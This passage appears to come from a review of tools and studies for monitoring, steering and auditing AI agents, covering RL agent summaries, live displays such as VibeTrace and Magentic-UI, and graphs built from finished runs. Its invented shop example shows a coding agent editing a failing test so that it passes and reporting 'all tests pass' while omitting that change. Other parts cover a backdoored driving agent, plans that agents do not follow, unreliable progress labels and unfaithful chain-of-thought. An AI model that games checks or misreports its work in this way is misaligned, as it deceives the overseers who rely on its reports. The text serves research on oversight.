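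### Do people know what to ask?

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without special training could understand the queries. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 people matched queries to videos and to written descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. They did better than chance on all six questions, and about 90% of people answered correctly on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

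This shows that people can read a query once they have one, but thinking of one is harder. In early trials, the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what they would like to see a Frogger agent do, and got vague answers such as "The Frog can jump longer". Menus prevent vague queries but limit people to facts the expert has listed. Participants in the motorway study wanted to see the car meet obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, none of which the menus offered.

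In a second study, Amitai and colleagues built a car that drove normally until it was in Lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. They proposed explanations after watching two example videos, then used their system to check them. An exact answer scored 3, a list that included the exact answer 2, and a partly correct answer 1.

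| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The ASQ-IT group improved, while the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with better ideas and lost some of them. This is partly due to the scoring. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users started with a 2, but nobody could score 2 at the end because people had to choose a single final answer. With so few people, chance could also easily explain the difference in exact answers.

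How people worked is more informative than their scores. One ASQ-IT user suspected that being above another car in Lane 2 was the trigger. They asked for clips of that situation, then for clips of the car above another car in other lanes, and then tested Lane 2 on its own. This ruled out the simpler explanations. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users couldn't run such a test because they had to wait for a relevant video to appear. Some also complained that the clips showed the moments just before a crash but not what led up to it. Importance is high when a collision is near, but the trigger may have come earlier.

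The students had a good reason to ask questions because they knew that the car had a fault and what it was. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. The same difficulty came up with the planning system that answers questions about conflicting goals. Amitai and colleagues propose that people start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression, then use ASQ-IT to follow up on anything odd. This seems sensible, but viewers would still have no reason to ask about a fault that never appears in the highlights.

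The researchers didn't test the investigation task on people without a technical background. They explain that exploring an agent takes motivation, and participants on paid survey sites want to finish quickly. A supervisor responsible for the robot would be more motivated, but might not have much more time.

### Written summaries against video

Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in an agent's behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. A program records in words what the agent sees and does at each step of 50 episodes. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives this log with a description of the task and writes a summary of the agent's behaviour. The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent and kept one that was moderately similar to the rest, because the most typical ones tended to be too general.

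They compared the result with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a small grid world, where an agent has to pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. The three agents were one with a wide view that heads for its target, one that sees only a three-by-three area, and one that acts at random. The analysis covered 192 people.

Each person first watched two minutes of one agent's complete episodes, then rated both kinds of summary. People rated the text higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In a second task, people received one kind of summary and had to find the matching agent among three short videos, once for each of the three agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the questions (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and neither kind of summary was ahead on all three. People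 with text were more confident on the question about the short-sighted agent.

People therefore clearly preferred text to video, and were about as accurate with either. The procedure partly explains the preference, because people had just watched the agent for two minutes, so more video could add little, while the text gave them something new. The identification task should have favoured video, since people with a video summary only had to match one video to another. Readers of text did about as well, which suggests that the text gave them a usable idea of the agent.

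Earlier results were similar. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a table and rules worked better than graphs for questions about coordination, and the pictures in VizXP barely helped people without a computer science background. Pictures are still the natural way to show where something is or how it moves. But a sentence can directly state a pattern that spans many moments, such as "it turns right whenever it reaches a wall", while a viewer of clips has to see several examples and notice what they have in common.

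A grid world is also easy to describe in words because it has a handful of objects, six actions and an exact record of where everything is. For a robot in a real yard, another program would first have to describe the camera images, and any mistakes it made would end up in the summary.

### What a written summary may invent

A badly chosen clip still shows something the agent did. A sentence may describe something that never happened.

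Admoni and colleagues checked for this by asking six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch two-minute videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The model's text covered about 81% of the points the students made. The students then judged the model's other points, and about 82% of all the points in its summaries matched their view, with half credit for partial matches. Every student rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

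Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented content was minimal. The experts' check can't fully confirm this, because they had seen only two minutes of behaviour, while the model had a log of 50 episodes. The experts might have rejected points that were true of episodes they hadn't seen, or accepted points that sounded plausible but were false.

The sample summary in the paper, about the agent with the wide view, contains several errors that a non-expert could spot. It refers to 70 episodes, although the log had 50. The model may have taken the number from the 70-step limit in its instructions. The summary also describes the agent as having "a limited perception range", although this agent could see everything in front of it. The instructions may have prompted this mistake, because they included a request to work out the field of vision and a note that the agent might see only part of the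 grid. Finally, the summary claims there is no evidence that the agent got stuck, although it failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a reader who has only the summary can't detect the ones that remain.

Readers are most likely to be misled by the reasons the text gives. Some participants preferred the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". But the model was given only a list of observations and actions, not the code or the agent's values, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour. An intention in a policy graph is a similar guess, but it comes with a number showing how often it holds.

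Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern in the text, which would let a reader check that the behaviour occurs. Clips can't confirm words such as "consistently", because a few examples will look the same whether the agent behaves that way in half of its episodes or in all of them. To confirm such words, the display would need a count of those episodes from the log.

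## Following and redirecting a language-model agent while it works

A language model wrote the summaries of learned agents, but it only described another program's behaviour. A language model can also be the agent itself, with tools such as a web browser or a file editor. At each step it reads the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls, and writes its next action. It may have written a plan at the start, but Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan only "advisory" because nothing makes the model follow it.

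The shipbuilding robot's planner accounted for every observation the robot might make, so a program could draw all the possible traces in advance as a tree. A coding agent has no such tree, because nobody can list everything that a web search or a failed test might return. A display can show the agent's plan in words and the steps it has taken, but it can draw little of what might happen next. The run may also last for hours, and the agent can change its plan at any point.

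### A coding run as a log

Suppose a shop's website takes discount codes off twice, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. An invented log of the run might read:

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Plan: find the discount code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix it, run all tests |
| 10:00:08 | Search for "discount": found in cart.py and checkout.py |
| 10:00:10 | Read cart.py (212 lines) |
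| 10:00:12 | Read checkout.py (140 lines) |
| 10:00:14 | Thought: both files subtract the discount, so removing one is enough |
| 10:00:24 | Edit cart.py: delete line 88 |
| 10:00:30 | Run all tests: 41 pass, 1 fails (cart should show the reduced price) |
| 10:01:10 | Thought: this test expects the old behaviour |
| 10:01:15 | Edit the failing test to expect the full price |
| 10:01:20 | Run all tests: 42 pass |
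| 10:02:00 | Reply: discounts now apply once and all tests pass |

The reply is true, but shoppers now see the full price in their cart and get the discount only when they pay. The agent chose which file to change without asking, altered the test that caught the problem, and never wrote the test it had planned. A real log would also contain the 352 lines of the two files, so a reader could easily miss all this. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that answered one baseball question incorrectly after exchanging 71 messages with more than 6,000 words.

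A structured display of the shop run could look like this, with the agent's thinking time added to the step that follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Plan | Search | Read cart | Read checkout | Edit cart | Test: failed | Edit test | Test: passed | Reply |
| Seconds | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 40 | 10 | 40 | |

Someone who knows software will probably stop at step 7, since editing a test right after it fails is suspicious. But the display leaves out the agent's reason for step 5, which was that removing either subtraction would be enough.

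### How VibeTrace draws a run

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws the runs of the coding agent OpenCode in much this way while the agent works. For each step, VibeTrace records the action, its output, the time, and the situation before and after. It sorts actions into 12 types, including searching, writing, running a command, asking for permission and starting a subagent (a helper that takes on part of the job).

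Each request has its own tab, which contains a card for each subtask or subagent. The card shows the steps as icons joined by arrows. Steps that took longer have larger icons, the icon's opacity shows how much text the model processed, and failed steps are red. The card also gives the total time and cost. Clicking an icon brings up the matching part of the conversation, and users can filter out the quick or cheap steps.

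Yan and colleagues say the arrows represent "temporal and causal dependencies", but they give no method for finding the causal ones. A planner can compute causal links because it stores the preconditions and effects of every action. A coding agent's actions don't come with this information. In the shop run, the arrow from "read cart" to "read checkout" would mean only that one happened after the other. The arrow from the failed test to the edit of the test would look the same, even though the failure led to the edit. A program could recover some causal links by noting which files each step reads and changes, but it would still miss the agent's belief that either fix would work.

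In one worked case, a user asked the agent to compare two techniques for building an app's interface and saw three steps marked with red icons in one branch. The first, a rejected web search, did no harm because later searches worked. The other two failed because the agent had no tool for writing files. The icons showed the user which steps had failed, but the explanation came from the agent's closing summary, and an agent's stated reasons may not match its behaviour.

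### Redirecting from an earlier step

Users can comment on a step, correct the final result, or redirect the run. To redirect it, they choose an earlier step and type an instruction, and the agent continues from there on a new branch. Everything before the fork stays. VibeTrace doesn't calculate which later steps the instruction affects, because the agent simply produces new ones. If the shop's owner forked the run before step 5 and told the agent to keep the reduced price in the cart, the two branches might be:

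| | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Edit cart | Test: failed | Edit test | Test: passed | Reply |
| New branch | Edit checkout | Test: passed | Reply | | |

In another worked case, an agent built a meal-suggestion website in a style the user disliked. The user forked the run just before building began, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked several questions about style. VibeTrace then compared the branches and saved the lesson as a "skill", a written instruction for future tasks. In a later project, the agent asked about style without a reminder.

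Yan and colleagues tested the drawings with 20 people who had used coding agents. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with VibeTrace's drawing and five with OpenCode's ordinary log. They got 95% right with the drawing and 76% with the log (p < 0.01), and took an average of 44 seconds per question with the drawing, compared with 100 with the log. This is good evidence that the drawing helps people find out what happened and what went wrong. No question covered what the agent would do next, and nobody redirected a run.

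Eight experienced users then tried the live system on a data analysis, a web application and their own projects. They gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but did not compare it with another system. Evidence that redirecting helps comes only from cases like the meal website. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of saved skills on a benchmark of real software faults, but a program simulated the user and gave the same few sentences of feedback every time. With saved skills, the agent fixed the fault in 68 of 100 runs (20 tasks, five runs each), up from 65 without them, and the cost fell by 15.5%.

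### Long runs and several agents

VibeTrace suits someone examining one run closely, while *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) is designed for people who leave several agents working for hours. Each agent appears as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk brings up a feed that separates the agent's reasoning, tool requests and results. A second view shows how long the agent spent on each activity, plotted against clock time. Someone returning in the morning could see that the agent spent most of the night on one test, which might not be obvious from a graph of steps in order.

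The two systems also differ in how people steer the agent. An AgentGUI user can send a message that interrupts the agent's current turn, or edit the task description, which the agent reads when the turn ends. Users can save and restore a whole desk, but Zhao and colleagues describe no way to fork a run from a chosen step. Because nobody can watch many agents at once, a language model can act as manager. It turns the task into a list of criteria, checks the log and files for evidence that they are met, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing.

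Eight people tested AgentGUI on finished runs from two research tasks: training an image classifier and improving the instructions for a program that answers medical questions. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one run with AgentGUI and the same number about another with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), although one score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about which files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time.

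A separate experiment tested the manager without people. Small language models had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. A single audit raised the completion rate at every model size, and the largest increase was from 44% to 78%. The scoring checked only whether the files existed. No group of agents got a second attempt without an audit, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt. Zhao and colleagues leave live steering by people to future work.

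### Editing the plan

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), work begins only after the user accepts a plan. The plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, each assigned to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files. Before accepting it, the user can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in a message.

A lead agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. It needs the user's approval to adopt a new plan. The user can also pause the run, change the remaining steps or take over the browser. Editing the plan works better than forking when the user can foresee the problem. If the shop's owner had added "keep the reduced price in the cart" to the plan, the agent would have had that instruction before it changed any files.

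However, the plan might not give the owner a reason to add that. In three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps. A step such as "Fix the discount fault" doesn't specify which file the agent will change. An agent can also change its approach within a step without consulting anyone, and the researchers often saw agents do more in a step than its description implied. Longer plans would reveal more but take longer to review.

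In a test of how much a person's help improves results, Magentic-UI solved 30.3% of 162 tasks alone and 51.9% with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had extra information, including a human-written solution plan. It also gave the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks, whenever the system failed to produce one, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better plans. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and current models would probably need less help.

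Twelve people also used the system, with no comparison system, to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices at the same time. Participants often edited the plan to suit their preferences, and one found this easier than creating a plan alone, though some complained that the agent ignored their changes during the run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report results from the same sessions. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, person and agent together got 16 wrong. In one, the participant believed a log entry that three items were in the basket, but the browser beside the log showed two.

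### When the plan stops being a forecast

A plan on the screen can look like a prediction of what the agent will do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how well plans predict what agents do. Agents wrote a plan, received it back as part of their instructions and then did the task. A program checked whether they carried out every planned step that it could match to an action, in the planned order. It allowed any number of extra actions between steps.

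Across three models, agents followed the plan in only 12–25% of runs on software faults and 42–68% of runs on websites. In a simulated household, the rate fell with plan length, from 37–50% for plans with four or five steps to 5–21% for those with six or seven and almost zero for longer ones. The test is strict, because skipping one step out of six counts as not following the plan. It is also imprecise. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed only modestly (a score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the program's judgments matched theirs about as well.

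Liu and colleagues used a measure that gives partial credit. They analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents had to find a fault, reproduce it with a test, patch it and validate the patch. Their score combines the share of planned phases that appear, the share that appear in the right order, and a penalty for other kinds of activity:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that does everything except reproduce the fault scores 3/4 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its combined score is about 0.83, which seems high for an agent that skipped a quarter of the plan. GPT-5 mini, one of the four models, usually skipped reproducing the fault. Repeating the plan to the agents every five steps made them depart from it less and helped them fix more faults.

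A designer can also force an agent to follow its plan. Oota and colleagues tested a program that never revises its plan. With the model DeepSeek-V4, it fixed 37% of the software faults, about the same as an agent that was free to depart from its plan (36%). On websites it completed 37% of the tasks, compared with 47% for the free agent. In both cases the plan would be a more dependable forecast of what the agent will do, but on websites the agent would fail more often. Other programs that allowed some revision did better than this one on both kinds of task.

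An agent's own progress reports can't fully make up for an unreliable plan. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end each message with a label for the stage of the task, then compared the label with the task's actual state. In the telephone-support tasks, labels from GPT-5.5 and an older model were correct at least 87% of the time before the agent acted and after it finished, but less than 12% of the time in between, when they mostly gave a stage that had already passed. GPT-6 Astra's labels were always correct in the middle of a task, once the researchers had removed some formatting, but it labelled finished tasks as finished only 48% of the time. Magentic-UI's progress bar depends on a similar judgement, because it advances when the lead agent decides that a step is complete. The survey drone's progress figure also jumped about, but it was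 at least based on a program's count of real steps.

### Going back to a message

If a run goes wrong, a person may want to return to the point where it did. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger for developers of agent teams, in which a lead agent sends written instructions to other agents that browse the web or write code. The user can pause the team, process one message at a time, or edit an earlier message and restart from there. Each restart appears as a new column beside the earlier ones, so the user can compare them.

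Restarting from an earlier point in the conversation requires removing the later messages and returning the agents to their earlier state. AGDebugger therefore saves each agent's state before every message. For a browsing agent, it saves the page's address and scroll position, but not programs running inside the page or changes on the website's servers.

Six people first used AGDebugger and a version without the restart feature to find errors in two failed runs. Five preferred the full version, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. Eight other people then got a list of the errors in one failed run and had 30 minutes to steer it to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing early messages, but the eight still gave the restart feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. More than half of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling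 the browsing agent to sort a table before reading it.

People were often unsure whether an edit had worked. A language model may answer differently when given the same messages twice, so a better result after an edit could be luck. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. Restarting without the edit would also be a useful check, including for a fork in VibeTrace.

### Before an action that can't be undone

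Restarting can't unsend an email, as Epperson and colleagues point out. Suppose the shop's owner now asks an agent to write to every customer who paid the wrong price. What the owner can see before the emails go out depends on the system:

| System | What the person can see | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | The accepted plan, then the proposed action | Yes, if a filter marks the action as risky |
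| AGDebugger | The message that asks an agent to act | Yes, if the user is processing messages one at a time |
| VibeTrace | The steps so far and any request for permission | Only if the coding agent asks permission |
| AgentGUI | The steps so far, with the latest activity | No, the user has to interrupt |

Magentic-UI has the clearest safeguard against irreversible actions. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always requests the user's approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. A click could open a menu or confirm a payment, so another language model determines whether approval is needed. AgentGUI runs its agents in isolated containers, which protect the user's computer but can't recall a sent email.

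If an agent asks for approval more often, some of its requests will seem unnecessary. Six of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket, though participants did want to be asked about payments and emails. Some also wanted to be able to change an action instead of only approving or rejecting it. A request to approve 300 emails shows the next action but not whether the list of customers is right. To judge that, the owner would have to see how the agent made the list, perhaps an hour earlier.

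### Watching without wasting time

Live displays are designed for someone who is watching. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work, and one had caught it searching the wrong folder, but watching usually felt like a waste of time and the logs were hard to follow. Eleven also switched to other work and then tended to lose track of the task. One kept missing the end of a run even while watching for it.

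Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat that reads the run and lists decisions the agent has made without being asked. It also suggests ideas to explore, but can't act on the work. The shop owner would learn more from a single line such as "removed the discount from the cart, not the checkout" than from the whole log. Sixteen people made a web application and a video, with and without the panel. With it, they switched away less, felt more involved and noticed things they had forgotten to specify.

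Their mental workload also rose, especially when suggestions came too often or looked too many steps ahead. Updates about the agent's current direction were the most useful. Similarly, previews in the shipbuilding study seemed to help more when they came just before people needed them. An update is more likely to inform people, and less likely to distract them, if it reports a choice they could still change rather than only confirming that the agent is busy.

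Even people who actively check can miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and looked at outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more faults on some than on others. The shop's owner could make the same mistake by rerunning the tests, since all 42 would pass. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring programs can find both the important choices that an agent didn't mention and evidence of them that a person can check.

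People may also check an agent's results less as the work goes on. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that people rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in the system they used at 5.5. The two ratings concern different things, so the rise is hard to interpret. People also checked the system's results less in the second half of the session because they were tired and wanted to finish, regardless of the quality of the results. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave their agents jobs small enough to review afterwards, so they could choose not to watch the agents work.

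## Graphs and reports made from finished language-model runs

The shop's owner still has to decide whether the agent's 300 emails are going to the right people. The log contains everything the agent did to make the list, but only in the order it happened. Nobody has to follow the run live once it has finished, so a program has time to work out which steps depended on which and to compare the run with others.

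### What the order of a log hides

Suppose the agent took five steps:

1. It queried the shop's database for orders with a discount code and saved them as orders.csv.
2. It copied the shop's letter template to template.txt.
3. It picked out the orders in orders.csv that had received the discount twice and saved the 300 customers as affected.csv.
4. It looked up the email addresses for affected.csv and saved them as contacts.csv.
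5. It wrote the emails from contacts.csv and template.txt.

In the log, step 2 comes between two unrelated steps, and the agent doesn't use step 2's result until step 5. This is easy to follow in a five-step log, but in a run with hundreds of tool calls, two related steps may be many pages apart. VibeTrace's arrows would not help much, because they mostly follow the order of the log.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns an ordinary log into a graph of how data passed between tool calls. Each tool call and each piece of data, such as a file, becomes a node. Arrows run from each call to the data it produced, and from that data to any later call that used it. In the example, one chain leads from the database query through orders.csv, affected.csv and contacts.csv to the emails, and a short branch from the template joins it at the last step. The owner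 can start at the emails and follow the arrows back to the query.

The log records what each call returned, so the arrows from calls to their outputs are easy to draw. The arrows from data to later calls are harder, because logs rarely record them. For each piece of data e from step j, the program collects the strings that identify it, K(e), such as a filename, a web address or a storage number. It draws an arrow from e to a later call i if

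K(e) ∩ refs(i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

where refs(i) is everything that the call's arguments refer to. The command in step 3 contains the name "orders.csv", so it gets an arrow from that file.

This rule misses data that the agent reads and retypes. If the agent notices in orders.csv that the fault began on 3 May and types that date into a later search, no filename connects the two steps. The program also looks for shared values, search terms and column names, and stores each match as a candidate. A language model reviews the candidates and proposes changes to the graph, which the program accepts only if they refer to existing nodes and follow the order of events. Some of these arrows will be wrong, since the same date could appear in two places by coincidence. AgentTrails lets readers tell exact matches, candidates and the model's changes apart, so they can decide which arrows to trust.

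### Two runs in one graph

Suppose the owner has the agent do the same task again. Steps 1 and 2 are the same, but at step 3 the agent searches the shop's support messages for the word "discount" and saves the 45 customers it finds as messages.csv. It then looks up their addresses and writes the emails as before. Both logs show five successful steps and a set of drafts. In the second graph, no arrow leaves orders.csv, so the owner can see at once that the agent fetched the orders and never used them.

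To compare the runs, AgentTrails merges calls that play the same part in each. It scores a pair of calls on features such as the tool, the kind of input and output, and the original source of the data, then takes a weighted average:

S = Σ w_m · s_m

Here s_m is the similarity on feature m, from 0 to 1, and the weights w_m add up to 1. The table uses three features and invented weights.

| Calls compared | Tool (weight 0.5) | Input and output (0.3) | Original source (0.2) | Similarity |
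|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 in both runs | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Step 4 in both runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

If the program merges calls that score above 0.7, the two address lookups become one node and the two versions of step 3 stay separate. The joint graph has one branch through the orders and another through the support messages, and they meet at the address lookup. Thicker arrows mark connections that occur in more runs. The owner can see that the runs differ only in how the agent chose the customers.

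With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the address lookups would score only 0.5, so they would stay separate and the runs would seem to differ for longer than they do. Wu and colleagues say that the weights still need principled tuning. Thick arrows have another limit, which is that they show only how common a connection is. If the agent had searched the support messages in nine runs out of ten, the thick arrow would lead to the wrong branch.

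The evidence for AgentTrails so far consists of two worked cases. In a physics calculation, the graph showed several constants feeding one intermediate result, which then fed two later calculations. In an analysis of cancer data, the researchers joined the three highest-scoring runs and found that the lower-scoring ones made extra calls away from the main path. The researchers already knew the scores, so the graph helped to suggest what to cut but wasn't needed to identify the best run. To check the graph's arrows, they have marked 234 dependencies in ten runs by hand. They call the first results promising but give no figures, and they haven't tested the display with users.

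### Labels for a repair that goes wrong

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a judgement of whether an agent that repairs faulty programs understood what it read. An arrow from a file to a command doesn't show this. TraceView splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, and draws a node for each. Arrows connect a thought to the action in the same step, and connect thoughts, actions and results to those in the next step.

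A person then chooses a label for each arrow from a list of 12, including "informative", "repetition", "no influence" and "misinterpretation". The display groups the labels into families, so a user can, for example, show only the loops in which the agent repeated itself. A simpler view shows one node per step.

When a test failed in the shop's coding run, the agent's next thought was that the test was checking for the old behaviour. A labeller who knows that the cart should show the reduced price would label the arrow from the result to that thought "misinterpretation", but one who accepts the agent's view would label it "informative", making it look like productive work. The graph's accuracy therefore depends on how well the labeller understands the fault.

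Labelling is also slow. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project that labelled 14,000 pairs from 120 repair runs, in which the first round alone took months. The labelled arrows also go no further than the next step, so TraceView couldn't show that a template from step 2 went into an email at step 5.

Five computer science researchers tried TraceView and rated it from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire. The median rating was 5 for whether TraceView was more efficient than raw logs and for whether its graph made a run easier to scan. The median was 4 for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, but one person gave it 1. Several wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of codes such as "T0". Nobody had to find a fault or answer questions with a right answer, so the ratings don't measure how accurately people read the graph.

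### Working back from a claim

Someone checking a finished run often starts from the agent's last message, such as "discounts now apply once and all tests pass", and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, build a graph for this purpose. Their program runs beside the coding agent Codex and works in layers:

- Trace records are copies of the session's messages, commands and outputs. A fixed program extracts them, with no interpretation.
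- Evidence nodes group closely related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots have nodes of their own.
- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting, executing, validating and claiming.

A language model builds the two upper layers and adds labelled arrows. An arrow can show that a step uses or produces a file, that a test checks a change, or that a result supports a claim.

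In the shop run, the owner would start at "all tests pass" and follow the arrow back to the run of 42 tests. Another arrow would lead to the test file from the edit that the reply left out.

In a similar case from a real session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported a single passing run. The graph of the session showed the two rounds separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which part of the function. In the other published case, an analysis of air quality, the graph linked the final report to a script that had crashed, its repair and the successful second attempt.

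Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid to review, not a source of truth, because the language model may group records badly or link a claim to a test that doesn't cover it. Generating the graph again from the same run may also give a different result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this instability across methods that summarise or segment logs by meaning. LEDGER helps reviewers check a suspicious arrow by letting them open the records with one click. This helps less with a missing arrow, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for it. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph than with the log.

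### Patterns across hundreds of runs

A joint graph suits a few runs of one task. Developers with hundreds of runs of many tasks usually read a few failures and guess at the pattern. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses several language models to propose patterns and check them in separate steps.

Models called scouts read a sample, typically 50 to 200 runs, and propose patterns. Other models, called investigators, each take one pattern and test it on all or a large part of the collection. For the shop, a scout might propose that the agent misses customers when it doesn't use the order data. The investigator would have a smaller model read each run and record whether the agent used that data. Ordinary code would then count how often the agent used it in good and bad runs. The investigator marks the pattern as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A coordinating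 model puts the confirmed patterns in a report, each with its frequency, quotations from the runs and often a suggested fix.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the agent gave 112 wrong answers for which it had used Python. In 94 of these (84%), the code ran without errors but solved the wrong problem. The report also describes 19 runs in which the agent cross-checked its work and never caught the mistake.

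To test whether such reports are useful, the researchers gave 12 software engineers 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from Insights Generator, and the other six received one from a simpler system of models that also divided the work between scouts and investigators but had no shared table of results.

| | Spreadsheet tasks solved | Professional tasks solved |
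|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| After engineers read the simpler team's report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| After engineers read the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |
| Difference between the reports | p = 0.016 | p = 0.053 |

The second column comes from 16 other engineers, who had two hours to improve an agent for long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The reports made little practical difference for this group.

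Everyone in a group read the same report, so the spreadsheet result shows that one report was more useful than another, but not that one system is better. No group worked without a report, and a separate experiment suggests that this omission matters. When a coding agent improved the spreadsheet agent by itself, the success rate rose from between 41% and 44% to 84% with reports from Insights Generator and to 78% with no report and no access to the runs, so most of the improvement needed no diagnosis.

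### What the reader of a report has to check

Manglik and colleagues checked the reports on the spreadsheet tasks and the exam. All 951 runs cited in the reports existed. A program recomputed the figures that were based on recorded facts, such as whether the answer was right, and all of them were correct. However, only 62% of the quotations from the spreadsheet runs and 41% of those from the exam runs matched the log word for word. The rest may be fair paraphrases, but the check couldn't confirm that.

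The program could confirm the 112 in the Python finding because the log records which answers were wrong and which runs used Python. The 94 depends on a language model's judgment of which code had solved the wrong problem, so the program couldn't confirm it. A reader who wants to rely on the 84% should open some of the 94 runs to see whether they agree with the model, and a few of the other 18 in case it missed any.

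The comparison behind a pattern needs checking too. If all 19 cross-checked runs were drawn from those with wrong answers, as the wording suggests, the finding that no check caught the mistake means little, because a run in which the check worked would probably have ended with a right answer and not been counted. An agent that makes many searches may also fail more often because hard tasks need more searches. Several runs of each task would help to show whether the searching or the difficulty explains the failures, but the exam and spreadsheet collections had only one run per task.

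An overall grade cannot replace these checks. The researchers used a language model to look for unsupported findings in four Insights Generator reports, then removed the ones it found. The models grading the reports chose the unfiltered version in 13 of 16 comparisons, apparently because it contained more findings. When 12 experts rated individual findings from the two spreadsheet reports, the averages were almost equal (4.25 and 4.22 out of 5), and the experts agreed very little with one another.

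### Written reasons and causes

The log of a language-model agent usually contains reasons as well as actions, and TraceView shows the reasons as separate nodes. The main objection to reading intentions from such a log is that the reason an agent wrote down may not have caused its action.

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer, and asked models to reason step by step. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons for the new answers and didn't mention the cues.

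Researchers have repeated the test on later models, which write long reasoning before they answer. They add a hint, select the cases in which it changes the answer, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that a 2025 study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own tests of 12 models with publicly available weights gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied with the method of classification, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

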